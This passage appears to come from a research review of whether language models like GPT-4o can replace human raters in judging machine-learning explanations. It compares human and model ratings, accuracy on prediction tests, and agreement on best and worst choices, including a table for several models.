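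Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, compared preference and benefit directly. They asked 38 people to identify irises from measurements, with one of two kinds of explanation or none, and to rate how well they understood the explanation and how useful it was. They also collected 38 sets of answers from GPT-4o on the same tasks. GPT-4o's ratings differed clearly between all three conditions, but its accuracy did not differ significantly. People's accuracy differed depending on whether they had an explanation, but their ratings did not differ clearly between the two kinds.

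A researcher who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would therefore have found a clear winner between two explanations that people rated about the same. GPT-4o's 38 answers were also so similar that the differences between explanations looked far more certain than they did in the ratings from 38 people.

Having a model take the prediction test instead of voting at least tries to measure the right thing, and three of the five studies by Kenny and colleagues did this. But it works only if the explanations that help the model also help people. When Kenny and colleagues tried a task of matching biographies to professions, the models did so well without explanations that adding them could make little difference. Researchers could check whether the same explanation methods help both people and models by giving both the same prediction test with several methods, including unfaithful ones.

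### Worst choices

No published study appears to test whether models reproduce people's worst votes on explanations. CBX-Bench compares pairs, so it has no separate worst vote. Kenny and colleagues report correlations for whole rankings, not how often a model identifies the lowest-ranked condition.

The nearest evidence comes from other material. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had people and models choose the best and worst of four texts. Agreement was higher on the worst text, but the paper calls this a likely artifact of the data. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues report how often each judge identified the same strongest and weakest proposal as the human panel, over 20 research questions:

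| Judge | Same strongest proposal | Same weakest proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 30% | 40% |

With 20 questions, a difference of five percentage points is one question, so only Gemini's results suggest a difference between best and worst choices. Models may have more trouble with explanations than with research proposals, because people reject explanations for being rude or confusing as well as uninformative, and a model judge that rewards information may overlook the first two faults. Researchers could easily test this by giving models the ballots from the loan study and checking whether they predict the 26 last-place votes for Evan's specific advice.
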